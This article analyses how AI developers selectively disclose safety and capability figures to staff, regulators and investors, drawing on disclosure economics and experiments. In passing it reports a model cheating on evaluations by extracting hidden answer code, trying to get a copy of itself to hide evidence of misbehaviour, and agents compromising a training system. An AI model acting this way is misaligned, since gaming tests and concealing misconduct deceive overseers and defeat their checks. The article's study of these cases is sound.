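# Selective disclosure of safety and capability figures by AI developers to staff and regulators

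## What developers report, to whom, and what counts as distortion

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They test those models, log what goes wrong with them, and track how much computing power and staff time each kind of work gets. Many of the resulting numbers stay inside the company. Outsiders can seldom check the ones that are released, because they lack access to the newest models and the logs. ETV Bharat pointed out in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that details about the technology and its risks come mainly from the companies themselves.

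A *figure* is any quantity that a developer states about safety or capability. *Selective disclosure* means giving out some figures and withholding others, or giving different figures to different audiences. Every company does some of this, often for good reasons, such as to avoid publishing instructions for making weapons. It becomes *distortion* when a disclosure leads its audience to believe something that the developer's own records don't support. Distortion can be downward (understatement) or upward (overstatement). Both terms are ambiguous unless the writer specifies what is understated or overstated, because understating danger is nearly the opposite of understating safety effort.

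### The figures and where they appear

The most familiar figures are capability scores, such as the share of programming problems a model solves. Tests for dangerous abilities use the same methods to measure whether a model could break into a company's network, take over AI research, or help a novice make a biological weapon. Safeguard failure rates measure how often a protection lets through what it should stop. Incident counts cover what models did wrong in actual use. For instance, METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, wrote in June that OpenAI had told it about cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

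Developers may also state how much computing power and staff they give to safety, but these figures depend heavily on what counts as safety work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how its researchers use AI, states that most of the computing power in certain training experiments on its Astra models between July 20 and August 6 went to runs for testing new safety and security measures. Those runs could be counted as safety work, or as part of getting a training system back into service after AI agents had compromised it.

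Other figures concern the share of research that AI does. OpenAI reported that its AI agents ran for 3.1 workdays in mid-August for every workday of human labour. Its method notes say that "researcher" covers anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase.

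Many of these numbers appear in a *system card*, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. Some companies call it a "model card". *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face had a card, but only 376 had fields specific to safety. The count excludes closed models such as Claude.

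A *safety framework* is a developer's published rules for which test results require which safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that older versions defined capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has sections on risk reports, redactions and outside review. Frameworks are much of the reason test scores matter. A score above a threshold can oblige a company to tighten its security or hold back a release, while a score below it adds no obligation.

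### From test to headline number

The *time horizon*, which METR devised to express how long a task an AI model can handle, is a good figure to take apart. Epoch AI, in *METR Time Horizons*, sets out the recipe. Skilled people do a set of tasks against the clock, the model tries the same tasks, and the evaluator fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In symbols:

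p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) picks the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Setting p to 80% gives the 80% horizon, t = h × 4^(−1/β). If β = 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a two-hour horizon at 80%. Both figures are accurate, and a developer can report whichever suits it.

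The choice of tasks affects a model's estimated horizon before anyone fits a curve. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, dropping or repairing some of the old tasks, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of the older GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR published the old and new results side by side and attributed the changes mainly to the tasks and random noise. The human timings are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take them eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

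*Elicitation* is the effort that goes into drawing out a model's best performance, through the wording of the prompts, the tools provided, the time to think, and the number of attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, shows how small shortfalls in elicitation can compound. If a test setup falls slightly short in nine respects, and each shortfall preserves 90% of the model's performance, only 39% remains (0.9^9). If each preserves 95%, 63% remains. *Frontier Lag* acknowledges that treating the nine shortfalls as independent is a simplification, so these percentages are more an illustration than a measurement.

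Developers can also be selective about which runs or averages they report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger, gives a worked example with an invented model. Under standard conditions the model averages 47.3%, and its best run reaches 68.8%. Better scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan and use tools) raises the average to 52.6%. With a larger resource limit and the best of five attempts as well, the score is 63.7%. Elsewhere, the paper uses an invented threshold of 60%, below which the developer has strong evidence that the dangerous ability is absent. If that threshold were applied to the worked example, the model would either pass or need further testing, depending on which score the developer reported.

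The scoring rule can affect the result even more. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated often, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's usual rule counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR published all three figures, though it regarded none of them as a robust measurement. A developer could have published only the figure that best supported its claims.

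Safety scores also depend on how they are measured. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between the two. The formats need different scoring methods, so the difference reflects the measurement and is not evidence that the model became safer. A cruder scoring rule that identifies refusals by keyword would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

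The last item is the threshold used to interpret the score. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state whether they set it before or after running the test. Thresholds can also change for innocent reasons. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI-driven research after readers pointed out unclear language, and described the change as minor.

### Who relies on the figures

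A developer's numbers have at least seven audiences, and each has its own decision to make.

| Audience | What it decides | Figures that bear on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Whether to stay, object or report a concern | Incidents, resources for safety, scores of unreleased models |
| Board | Whether to approve a release or replace managers | Test results against the safety framework, incidents |
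| Union | What to demand on jobs, workload and safety | Share of work done by AI, staffing |
| Regulator | Whether to investigate, penalise or write new rules | Tests for dangerous abilities, incidents, safeguard failures |
| Investors | Whether to buy, and at what price | Capability scores, speed of research, legal exposure |
| Customers | Whether to trust a model with their work and data | Capability scores, safeguard failures |
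| Public | What to ask of politicians, and how worried to be | Whatever reaches the press |

Giving these groups different figures can be good practice. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers publish summaries about the models they use in-house and give sensitive details, such as the split of computing power, to regulators and auditors in confidence. The law already requires developers to report some of this to regulators. Different versions become a problem when they cover the same information but contradict each other.

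Developers also have reasons to give different audiences different impressions. A developer that is raising money benefits if investors think its models are very capable, but it may want regulators to think the same models are tame. It may also overstate danger, because a frightening model is impressive and alarm can build support for rules that burden rivals more. Anthropic faced all of these incentives in 2026. Fortune reported in June that the company, worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public, was urging an industry-wide pause and had cited the 80% of code figure as part of its case. Some readers could take that figure as a warning and others as an advertisement. Staff were also an audience for the company's safety claims. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", Anthropic pointed to its tests and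 its safety framework, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. None of this is evidence that anyone distorted a figure, but it explains why the direction of a distortion is hard to guess in advance.

### Six forms of distortion

Only one of the six forms, the *false statement*, requires a lie. It is a figure that the developer's own records contradict. The standard example is Volkswagen, which deliberately manipulated emissions data and tests for its diesel vehicles, as McCaslin and colleagues recount.

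*Omission* means leaving out a figure that would have changed the audience's mind. Asbestos producers promoted their product as harmless while their internal research contradicted the claim. An omission does less harm when readers are told about it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

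*Delay* means releasing a figure after the decision it should have informed. Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. The lag in an AI developer's report can be much shorter, and the report can give a cutoff date. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers events up to July 15. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi thought this lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

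A developer makes a *favourable choice of measure* when it reports the most flattering of several true numbers. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These figures measure different things, and quoting only one would leave a very different impression from quoting only the other. A caveat can do much to prevent a misleading impression. In June Anthropic wrote that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but added that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

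*Weak testing* is probably the hardest form to prove, because the developer has no higher score hidden in its files. It runs a test badly, gets a low score, and reports that score accurately. McCaslin and colleagues describe a version of this in which a developer tests a model only with its safeguards on, so the model looks less dangerous than it would be once somebody finds a way around them. The distortion is in concluding that the model cannot do something because it did not do it in the test, which the records do not support.

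*Narrowed scope* means giving a true figure for a part that the audience takes for the whole. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated in one autumn system card that its progress had sped up about 1.7 times, and counting further unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9. The lower figure may not have been meant to mislead, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on which models are counted.

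### Error, and knowledge that grows

A developer can report a wrong figure honestly. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter) for chemical and biological dangers, and revised a past risk rating. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, the company had not noticed the gap earlier. On that account, its earlier statements matched its records, but the records were wrong. If someone had known about the gap and kept quiet, this would be a case of omission.

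Distortion is harder to tell apart from a developer updating its estimate. In August Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). In early November the company told investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) defines that threshold as progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause.

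The statements to the public and to investors were made nearly three months apart, and Anthropic had finished training newer models in between, so the differences between them are weak evidence of distortion. Whether there was distortion in August is a harder question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is a dispute about how to interpret uncertain evidence, and by itself it is far from enough to show concealment.

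Outsiders usually cannot tell distortion from error or from updating, because they know neither what the developer's records supported on the day it made a statement nor how soon it corrected the statement once the records changed.

### What the different kinds of evidence can bear

Because the records are closed, much of the evidence is indirect. Economic theory can predict when a firm that knows more than its audience would gain by withholding information or shading a number, given assumptions about costs and checks, but it cannot establish that any firm did so. Experiments test those predictions on people playing for small sums. They can isolate the effect of an audit or a penalty, but their subjects are in a very different position from a developer with a release date. Studies of company accounts examine real firms that deal with unions, but they concern profits and cash, mostly outside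 AI, and usually have to infer manipulation from statistical patterns.

Testimony from staff and directors comes closer to showing what a developer told its own people, but it is partial because witnesses saw only some of the records and many speak after a falling-out with the company. Legal complaints contain detailed accusations, which remain accusations until a court or regulator makes a finding or the company admits the facts.

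Published safety reports let readers spot missing tests and compare documents. They can also reveal a weak argument while leaving a false figure undetected. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May, with access to some non-public material, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. That judgment does not show that the conclusion was false or insincere.

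On-site investigation provides the strongest evidence of whether a figure matches a company's records, because investigators get closest to the records themselves. But what they can examine depends on the company's consent. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warns that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Investigators' findings also apply to a particular company at the time of the visit, and reveal little about developers that have not allowed anyone to investigate.

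## What disclosure theory predicts

Since around 1980, economists have built models of what a seller who knows a product's quality will tell a buyer who doesn't. They mostly had salesmen and company managers in mind, but the models also fit AI developers with private test results fairly well. The best-known result is that a developer will disclose even bad figures if it can prove them and its audience knows they exist. Much of the later research is about why real firms so often withhold information.

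### Unravelling

Suppose four developers each sell one model, and the models have safety scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, where 4 is the safest. Each developer can prove its model's score for free or say nothing, but it cannot lie. Customers know the four scores but not which model has which, and they pay more for a model they believe is safer. If all four developers stay silent, customers pay for each model as if its score were the average, 2.5.

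The developers with scores of 3 and 4 prove their scores, because customers will then value them at more than 2.5. Customers then know that the two silent developers have scores of 1 and 2, and value each at 1.5. The developer with a 2 now has a reason to disclose as well, which leaves only the developer with a 1, whose score customers know even if it stays silent. This process is called *unravelling*. Customers take silence to mean the worst possible news, so everyone with provable information discloses it. The developers don't need to go through these rounds in public, because each can follow the reasoning in advance.

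A seller can be pushed to disclose even without competitors. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a sole seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the seller promises "at least six" apples in a box, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. One developer facing one regulator is in the same position as this seller.

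*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a short proof for "persuasion games", in which a salesman or a regulated firm chooses what data to show a buyer or a regulator. In our example, each of the four developers can secure a valuation equal to its true score by disclosing it, so none will accept less. Rational customers are right on average, so the valuations must average 2.5, as the scores do. If one valuation were above the developer's true score, another would have to be below it, so every valuation must equal the true score.

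Where this argument holds, a legal duty to disclose adds nothing to a ban on lying. But it holds only if proof is free and the audience knows what information the developer has. In Milgrom's version, the buyer can even check the statement "I have reported everything I know", which a reader of a system card usually can't do.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to look at only some of the seller's results. The seller shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that each missing result is no better than the worst one shown. If a developer ran ten safety tests and published scores of 90, 85 and 80, a sceptical reader would assume the other seven scored 80 or below. The reader can draw this inference only if they know that there were ten tests. The favourable selection wouldn't fool such a reader, but they would still learn very little about the other seven.

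### Costs, and decisions with few options

Disclosure is rarely free. A developer may have to pay an auditor, reveal methods to rivals or show attackers where a safeguard is weak. The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost to the model in 1983. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives the resulting cut-off T, below which a firm stays silent:

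T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

c is the cost of disclosure and x is the firm's score. The left side is the score of a firm at the cut-off T, minus the cost of disclosing. The right side is the audience's estimate of that firm's score if it doesn't disclose. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average score below T is T/2, so T = 2c. If the cost is 0.1, firms that score below 0.2 don't disclose. If it is 0.5 or more, no firm does.

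Smith points out that disclosure doesn't change the audience's estimate on average, since some firms gain what others lose. The cost of disclosing is therefore a pure loss to firms, so they would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. This would give developers a reason to favour an industry custom of not publishing some figure, even if many of them had good scores.

The cost of disclosure can also fall over time, as a secret method becomes common knowledge. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, notes that the cut-off would then fall too, which could help explain why firms report some numbers late. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises a later result of Verrecchia's that firms disclose more readily when their information is precise, because withholding it hurts them more. By that logic, developers can more easily withhold results from noisy tests of dangerous abilities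 than from well-established ones.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that every firm may disclose, even when disclosure is costly, if extremely bad outcomes are common enough. Silence then looks so alarming that even firms with poor results disclose to distinguish themselves from the worst. This could apply to catastrophic risks from AI, but only if the audience takes the worst cases seriously.

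Models with a fixed disclosure cost also leave out cases in which good news can harm a firm. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which another party can take an action that harms the firm, and is more likely to do so when the news is good. In some equilibria the firm discloses only moderate values. A capability score fits this model when investors reward a high score but a regulator might respond to it with a ban. A developer might then publish middling scores and withhold both disappointing and alarming ones, and outsiders wouldn't know whether a withheld score was low or high.

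Unravelling also requires an audience that responds to small differences. Customers can pay slightly more for a slightly better model, but a regulator may have only two choices, to allow a release or to ban it. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) study decisions like this in *Withholding Verifiable Information*. The numbers in one of their examples, about a seller, also apply to a regulator that allows a release if it expects a safety score of at least 0.75. Scores are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every developer disclosed its exact score, the top quarter would pass. But suppose every developer scoring 0.5 or more proves only that it scored at least 0.5. The average in that group is 0.75, so the regulator allows all of their releases, and none of them has a reason to disclose more. Twice as many developers pass as under exact disclosure, and none has made a false claim.

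Full disclosure is still possible in that model, and the regulator would prefer it, but developers that can choose the form of the test have an interest in the outcome with less disclosure. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. A safety framework that requires only the statement "below the threshold" is also a pass/fail test, though a developer may have chosen it because it is easy to apply.

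### Doubt about whether a measurement exists

The costs above don't explain why firms withhold information that seems harmless to release. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explains why managers hold back forecasts that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. Outsiders aren't sure whether a manager has a forecast, and a manager without one can't prove it, so a manager with a bad forecast can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has none.

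Suppose safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a developer has no score with probability q. Suppose also that disclosure is free and lying is impossible. By the same reasoning, developers with scores below some cut-off s stay silent, as do those with no score.

The silent developers fall into two groups. Those with no measurement make up a share q of all developers and have an average true safety of 0.5. Those hiding a score make up (1 − q)s of all developers and average s/2. The audience can't tell the groups apart, so its estimate for any silent developer is the weighted average:

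E = [q × 1/2 + (1 − q)s × s/2] / [q + (1 − q)s]

A developer that scores exactly s must do equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so E = s. Substituting s for E and multiplying out gives

(1 − q)s² + 2qs − q = 0

The positive solution is

s = (√q − q)/(1 − q) = √q/(1 + √q)

At q = 0.5 the cut-off is about 0.41. Half of all developers are silent because they have no score, and another 21% because their score is below 0.41. Those hiding a score average 0.21, but the audience rates them at 0.41, about twice their true average. This hurts the developers that have no score, because the audience also rates them at 0.41, below their true average of 0.5.

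Even with only a little doubt, at q = 0.01, the cut-off is about 0.09, and nine in ten silent developers are hiding a bad score. As q approaches 1, the cut-off approaches 0.5, because the audience learns almost nothing from silence. Bertomeu and colleagues give an equation that combines doubt with disclosure costs. With q = 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, it gives a cut-off of about 0.52.

q probably differs a great deal between figures. Outsiders can safely assume that a developer has run the standard programming tests, so silence about those should look bad. They have much less reason to assume that it has calculated what share of its computing power goes to safety, or counted a new kind of incident. Smith suggests that when managers clearly have the information, disclosure costs are more likely to explain their silence.

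A figure can become harder to withhold once outsiders know it exists, even if they haven't seen it. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that the cut-off above which firms disclose falls as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. A leak confirming only that a test took place could therefore push a developer to publish the result.

Doubt about how much evidence exists has a similar effect. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades with its own money before it opens to investors. Outsiders don't know when trading began, so the manager can drop bad early weeks and present the rest as the whole record. However long that record is, investors can't rule out earlier losses. An incident log has the same weakness if outsiders don't know when the developer began keeping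 it.

### How not testing can shelter silence

So far q has been a matter of luck, but a developer can choose whether to test. If it never tests, it can truthfully say it has no result, and it gets the same benefit of the doubt as any other silent developer. It also has no document that could embarrass it later.

Whether this pays depends on whether the law requires disclosure. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) finds that, rather perversely, sellers will decline to test and disclose only when disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, a seller seems to have little to lose from a cheap test, since it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Buyers know this, so they stop believing that a silent seller has not tested. As q falls towards zero, they take silence as a sign of a bad result, and sellers no longer benefit from staying silent.

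A duty to disclose test results prevents developers from hiding bad ones, but it can also discourage testing. Suppose a regulator allows any model with an expected safety score of at least 0.4, and assumes the average score of 0.5 for untested models. An untested model is then allowed. A developer that tests and must publish the result has a 40% chance of scoring below 0.4 and losing its permission, and gains nothing from a high score, so it is better off not testing. Requiring developers to test as well as disclose would close this gap, but they could still comply by running a weak test that was unlikely to find anything.

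*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) models a firm that decides how much to spend on learning about its product and risks a fine if it hides what it finds. In the model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages the firm from looking. The best policy for the regulator may therefore leave some selective reporting in place.

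### Claims nobody can check

In the models so far, developers can withhold a figure but not invent one. For many statements about internal matters, such as how much AI has sped up research, outsiders have no proof either way. Economists call such statements *cheap talk*, meaning that the speaker can make them freely and nobody can verify them or hold the speaker to them.

Cheap talk can still carry information if the two sides want roughly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the speaker will in effect reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Suppose the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the developer wants its audience's estimate to be 0.1 too high. The developer can then credibly say "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above, and the audience will estimate the midpoint of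 the range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the true figure is 0.3, the developer wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it has no reason to prefer either word. More precise claims wouldn't be credible, because the developer would be tempted to inflate them. In this example, if the developer wants an estimate at least 0.25 too high, the audience should ignore what it says.

The more closely the interests of sender and receiver align, the narrower the ranges the sender can credibly report. Engineers who need accurate incident counts to fix a safeguard share an interest in the truth with their managers, so what they tell each other should be quite informative. A developer that wants a regulator to believe its model is safe, whether or not it is, cannot credibly say so without proof.

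In these models the audience is never wrong on average, because it takes the speaker's motives into account. The models predict vagueness and silence more readily than successful lies. A developer can systematically mislead only an audience that is more trusting than the models assume. Some speakers are also more honest than the models assume, and Farrell and Rabin take results from bargaining experiments as a sign that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie.

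### Several audiences that want opposite news

A developer would like investors to believe that AI does much of its research, and may want a union to believe that AI does little, so that the union worries less about jobs. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) describes a similar case, in which a firm wants the highest possible bond rating and the lowest possible wage demands. Neither audience should believe what the firm says in private, since it would say the same whatever the truth. But a public statement reaches both audiences, so a claim that helps the firm with one hurts it with the other.

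In their model the truth is one of two states, here that AI does a high or a low share of the research. Each audience either believes the truth or believes the opposite. The developer compares its payoff in the two cases, and a negative number means that it would rather have that audience believe the opposite. These payoffs are invented:

| AI's true share of research | Gain if investors believe the truth | Gain if the union believes the truth | Total from a truthful public statement |
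|---|---|---|---|
| High | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Low | −1 | +4 | +3 |

In private, the developer would lie to investors when the share is low and to the union when it is high. In public, it does better by telling the truth in both states, because both totals are positive. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*. It requires the union to matter more to the developer when the share is low, and investors to matter more when it is high. The numbers above could fit a developer that depends heavily on its staff when AI does little of the work, so that a dispute would hurt it most then. If investors mattered more in both states, say −5 from investors and +2 from the union when the share is low, the total would be −3 and the public statement wouldn't be credible.

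The presence of a second audience can also discipline a developer, making it honest with an audience it would otherwise mislead. The reverse, *subversion*, happens when a developer would be honest with one audience in private but not with a second audience listening. For example, it might tell a regulator frankly about a failed safeguard in confidence, but play the failure down if customers could hear. That is a reason to allow some confidential reporting, as Charnock and colleagues recommend. But confidentiality also removes the discipline of a single public statement, because a developer can give each audience the figure it wants that audience to believe.

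The developer can do even better by staying silent. Suppose investors assume a high share unless they hear otherwise, and the union assumes a low one. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a wrong belief is worth zero on this scale. Silence therefore gives the developer 5 when the share is high and 4 when it is low, compared with 3 for telling the truth in public. It leaves both convenient assumptions in place, and the developer makes no claim to either side.

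Researchers have paid less attention to how disclosers choose their audience than to how they choose what to disclose. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022), in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness*, say that the literature has neglected the choice of audience.

### When a false figure pays

A developer that can state a false figure, and cares only about money, will do so when

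g > p × F

where g is the gain from the false figure, p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty. The condition assumes that the developer keeps its gain even if caught. If it would have to give the gain up, a false figure pays only when (1 − p)g > pF. With a gain of $10 million and a 5% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $200 million to deter in the first case and $190 million in the second. Legal fines are only one part of F, which also includes lost customers, departing staff and the effect on later statements.

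The chance of detection depends partly on how many people know. If n people know the true figure and each has an independent chance r of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − r)^n. With r at 1%, five people give a 5% chance of a leak and fifty give 39%. The penalty needed to deter misreporting that gains the developer $10 million therefore falls from about $200 million to about $25 million. The assumption of independence is unrealistic, since staff talk to each other and one leak can encourage the next. Still, the formula suggests that a developer would find it harder to falsify a widely shared incident count than to run a weak test, because few people may realise what a stronger test would have shown.

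Rivals may also expose a false claim. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, show that firms have an incentive to test competitors' products for violations that could block those products from sale, and that testing by a regulator can displace this testing. AI developers can test models that rivals sell publicly, but they can't check rivals' unreleased models or staffing records.

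Reputation works more slowly. A manager who cared only about today's share price would never volunteer bad news, yet Smith notes that managers often do, and suggests that they may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits over late disclosure. Bertomeu and colleagues likewise find many negative surprises in a sample of managers' earnings forecasts. These managers work for listed companies, which publish their actual earnings within months, so their forecasts can be checked. A developer's claim about its safety effort may never be checked in a comparable way, and an undiscovered distortion does little damage to the developer's reputation.

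### Predicted direction by audience

The table applies these models to six audiences. Its entries are inferences about incentives and don't describe the conduct of any developer.

| Audience | Predicted direction | Counter-incentive | Strength of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Overstate capability and research speed; understate legal exposure | Lawsuits, and loss of reputation when results disappoint | Fairly clear |
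| Recruits | Overstate capability and safety effort | Those who join can compare the claims with what they see, and warn others | Fairly clear |
| Current staff | Overstate safety effort; understate incidents | Staff already know part of the truth, need accurate figures for their work, and can leak | Ambiguous for danger |
| Union | Understate profits and ability to pay; share of work done by AI could go either way | Investors hear the opposite claim; staff can check some of the figures | Ambiguous for AI's share of work |
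| Regulator considering a ban | Understate dangerous capability; overstate safeguards | Penalties, leaks, and capability claims already made to investors | Clear in direction, less so in form |
| Regulator considering rules that burden rivals | Overstate the danger of the technology, and the developer's own safeguards | The rules may bind the developer too, alarm may lead to a ban, and rivals can dispute the claims | Ambiguous |

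The union row is uncertain because either a low or a high figure for AI's share of the work could help the company in bargaining. A low figure calms fears about jobs and weakens the case for protections, while a high figure weakens a threat to strike by implying that the company could manage without its staff. Which effect matters more depends on whether the union is mainly bargaining over job security or pay, and on whether staff believe they could be replaced.

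Managers may want to play down danger to current staff to prevent resignations. They may also want to play it up, to make staff follow security rules or to persuade them that the company's work is important. Predictions about what managers tell staff about safety effort are firmer, because it is hard to see what a developer would gain by understating that effort to its own staff.

Whether a developer has an incentive to show regulators an alarming figure depends on which policy it expects. The figure can help the case for a testing requirement that a large developer can afford and a small rival can't, but it also supports a ban, and the developer often can't know which policy a government will choose.

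## Experiments on silence, lying and auditing

### How people read silence

The unravelling argument holds only if the audience assumes the worst when a company says nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this. In their laboratory game, a sender with private information could disclose it or keep quiet, and a receiver then acted on what they heard. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were too trusting about what senders had withheld, at least when they got no repeated feedback.

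The senders seem to have expected this. How much they withheld was closely related to what they thought receivers would do, and on average they were right. Changing the earlier example of four developers, with safety scores of 1 to 4, shows why this can last. Suppose customers value any model with an undisclosed score at 2.2. The developers with scores of 3 and 4 still disclose, but the developer with a 2 does better by withholding its score, as does the developer with a 1. Their models have an average score of 1.5, so customers overvalue them by an average of 0.7, and neither developer would gain by disclosing.

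Feedback matters for AI because readers of a system card may never learn what a missing test showed, so they get few chances to become more sceptical.

### Labels that are only partly informative

A true figure can also leave out something the audience needs. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 online participants to make 30 decisions each about whether a skin lesion looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Participants earned 10 pence for each correct answer.

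Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score for each. Every system with a low score was bad, but a third of the bad systems had high scores because the score didn't reflect those systems' poor data. A seventh group, with nine bad systems, also saw a rating for data quality and could identify the one good system with certainty.

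The scores should have mattered most to the groups with six bad systems. In those groups, an AI system picked at random would be right 45% of the time, less than the 55% the researchers expected of people working alone. One picked from the systems with high scores would be right 65% of the time. In theory, then, participants should have used the AI systems if they had the scores and worked alone otherwise.

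The scores had no clear effect on how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. The odds of picking a bad system fell by about 91% when three were bad, 60% when six were, and 55% when nine were. Participants with scores got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten when there were three bad systems and 0.8 more when there were six. With nine, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. In that case, even the high-scoring systems were right only about a third of the time, yet participants still delegated about a third of their decisions.

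So a truthful but incomplete label helped people choose between systems but did little to help them decide whether to use one at all. Similarly, a capability score in a system card may help a customer pick the better of two models without helping a regulator judge whether either is safe to release.

Even participants who could identify the good system delegated only 58% of their decisions, and so lost the equivalent of about five correct answers each. Participants without scores learned after every decision whether it had been right, but their estimates of how many systems were bad barely improved over 30 rounds. Because Erlei and colleagues set the labels themselves, they measured how people respond to partial disclosure but not which figures a developer would choose to disclose.

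### Lies in bargaining

Bargaining experiments let people make false statements. In *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (Boles, Croson and Murnighan, 2000), anonymous pairs played four rounds of a game in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder rejects the offer, the proposer gets nothing and the responder gets a small fallback payment. The sums were $27, $47, $25 and $13, and the fallbacks ranged from $1 to $5.

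In some pairs the responder knew only that the sum was between $10 and $50, and in some the proposer knew only that the fallback was between $1 and $8. Both players could send written messages, so a proposer with $47 could claim to have very little to share. Participants expected only two rounds. After those two rounds, the researchers revealed the true amounts to some pairs, then had everyone play two more with the same partner.

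Proposers and responders used deceptive tactics about equally often, but proposers told more outright lies. They were most deceptive when they had the most to gain. Both sides deceived more when their private information was never revealed.

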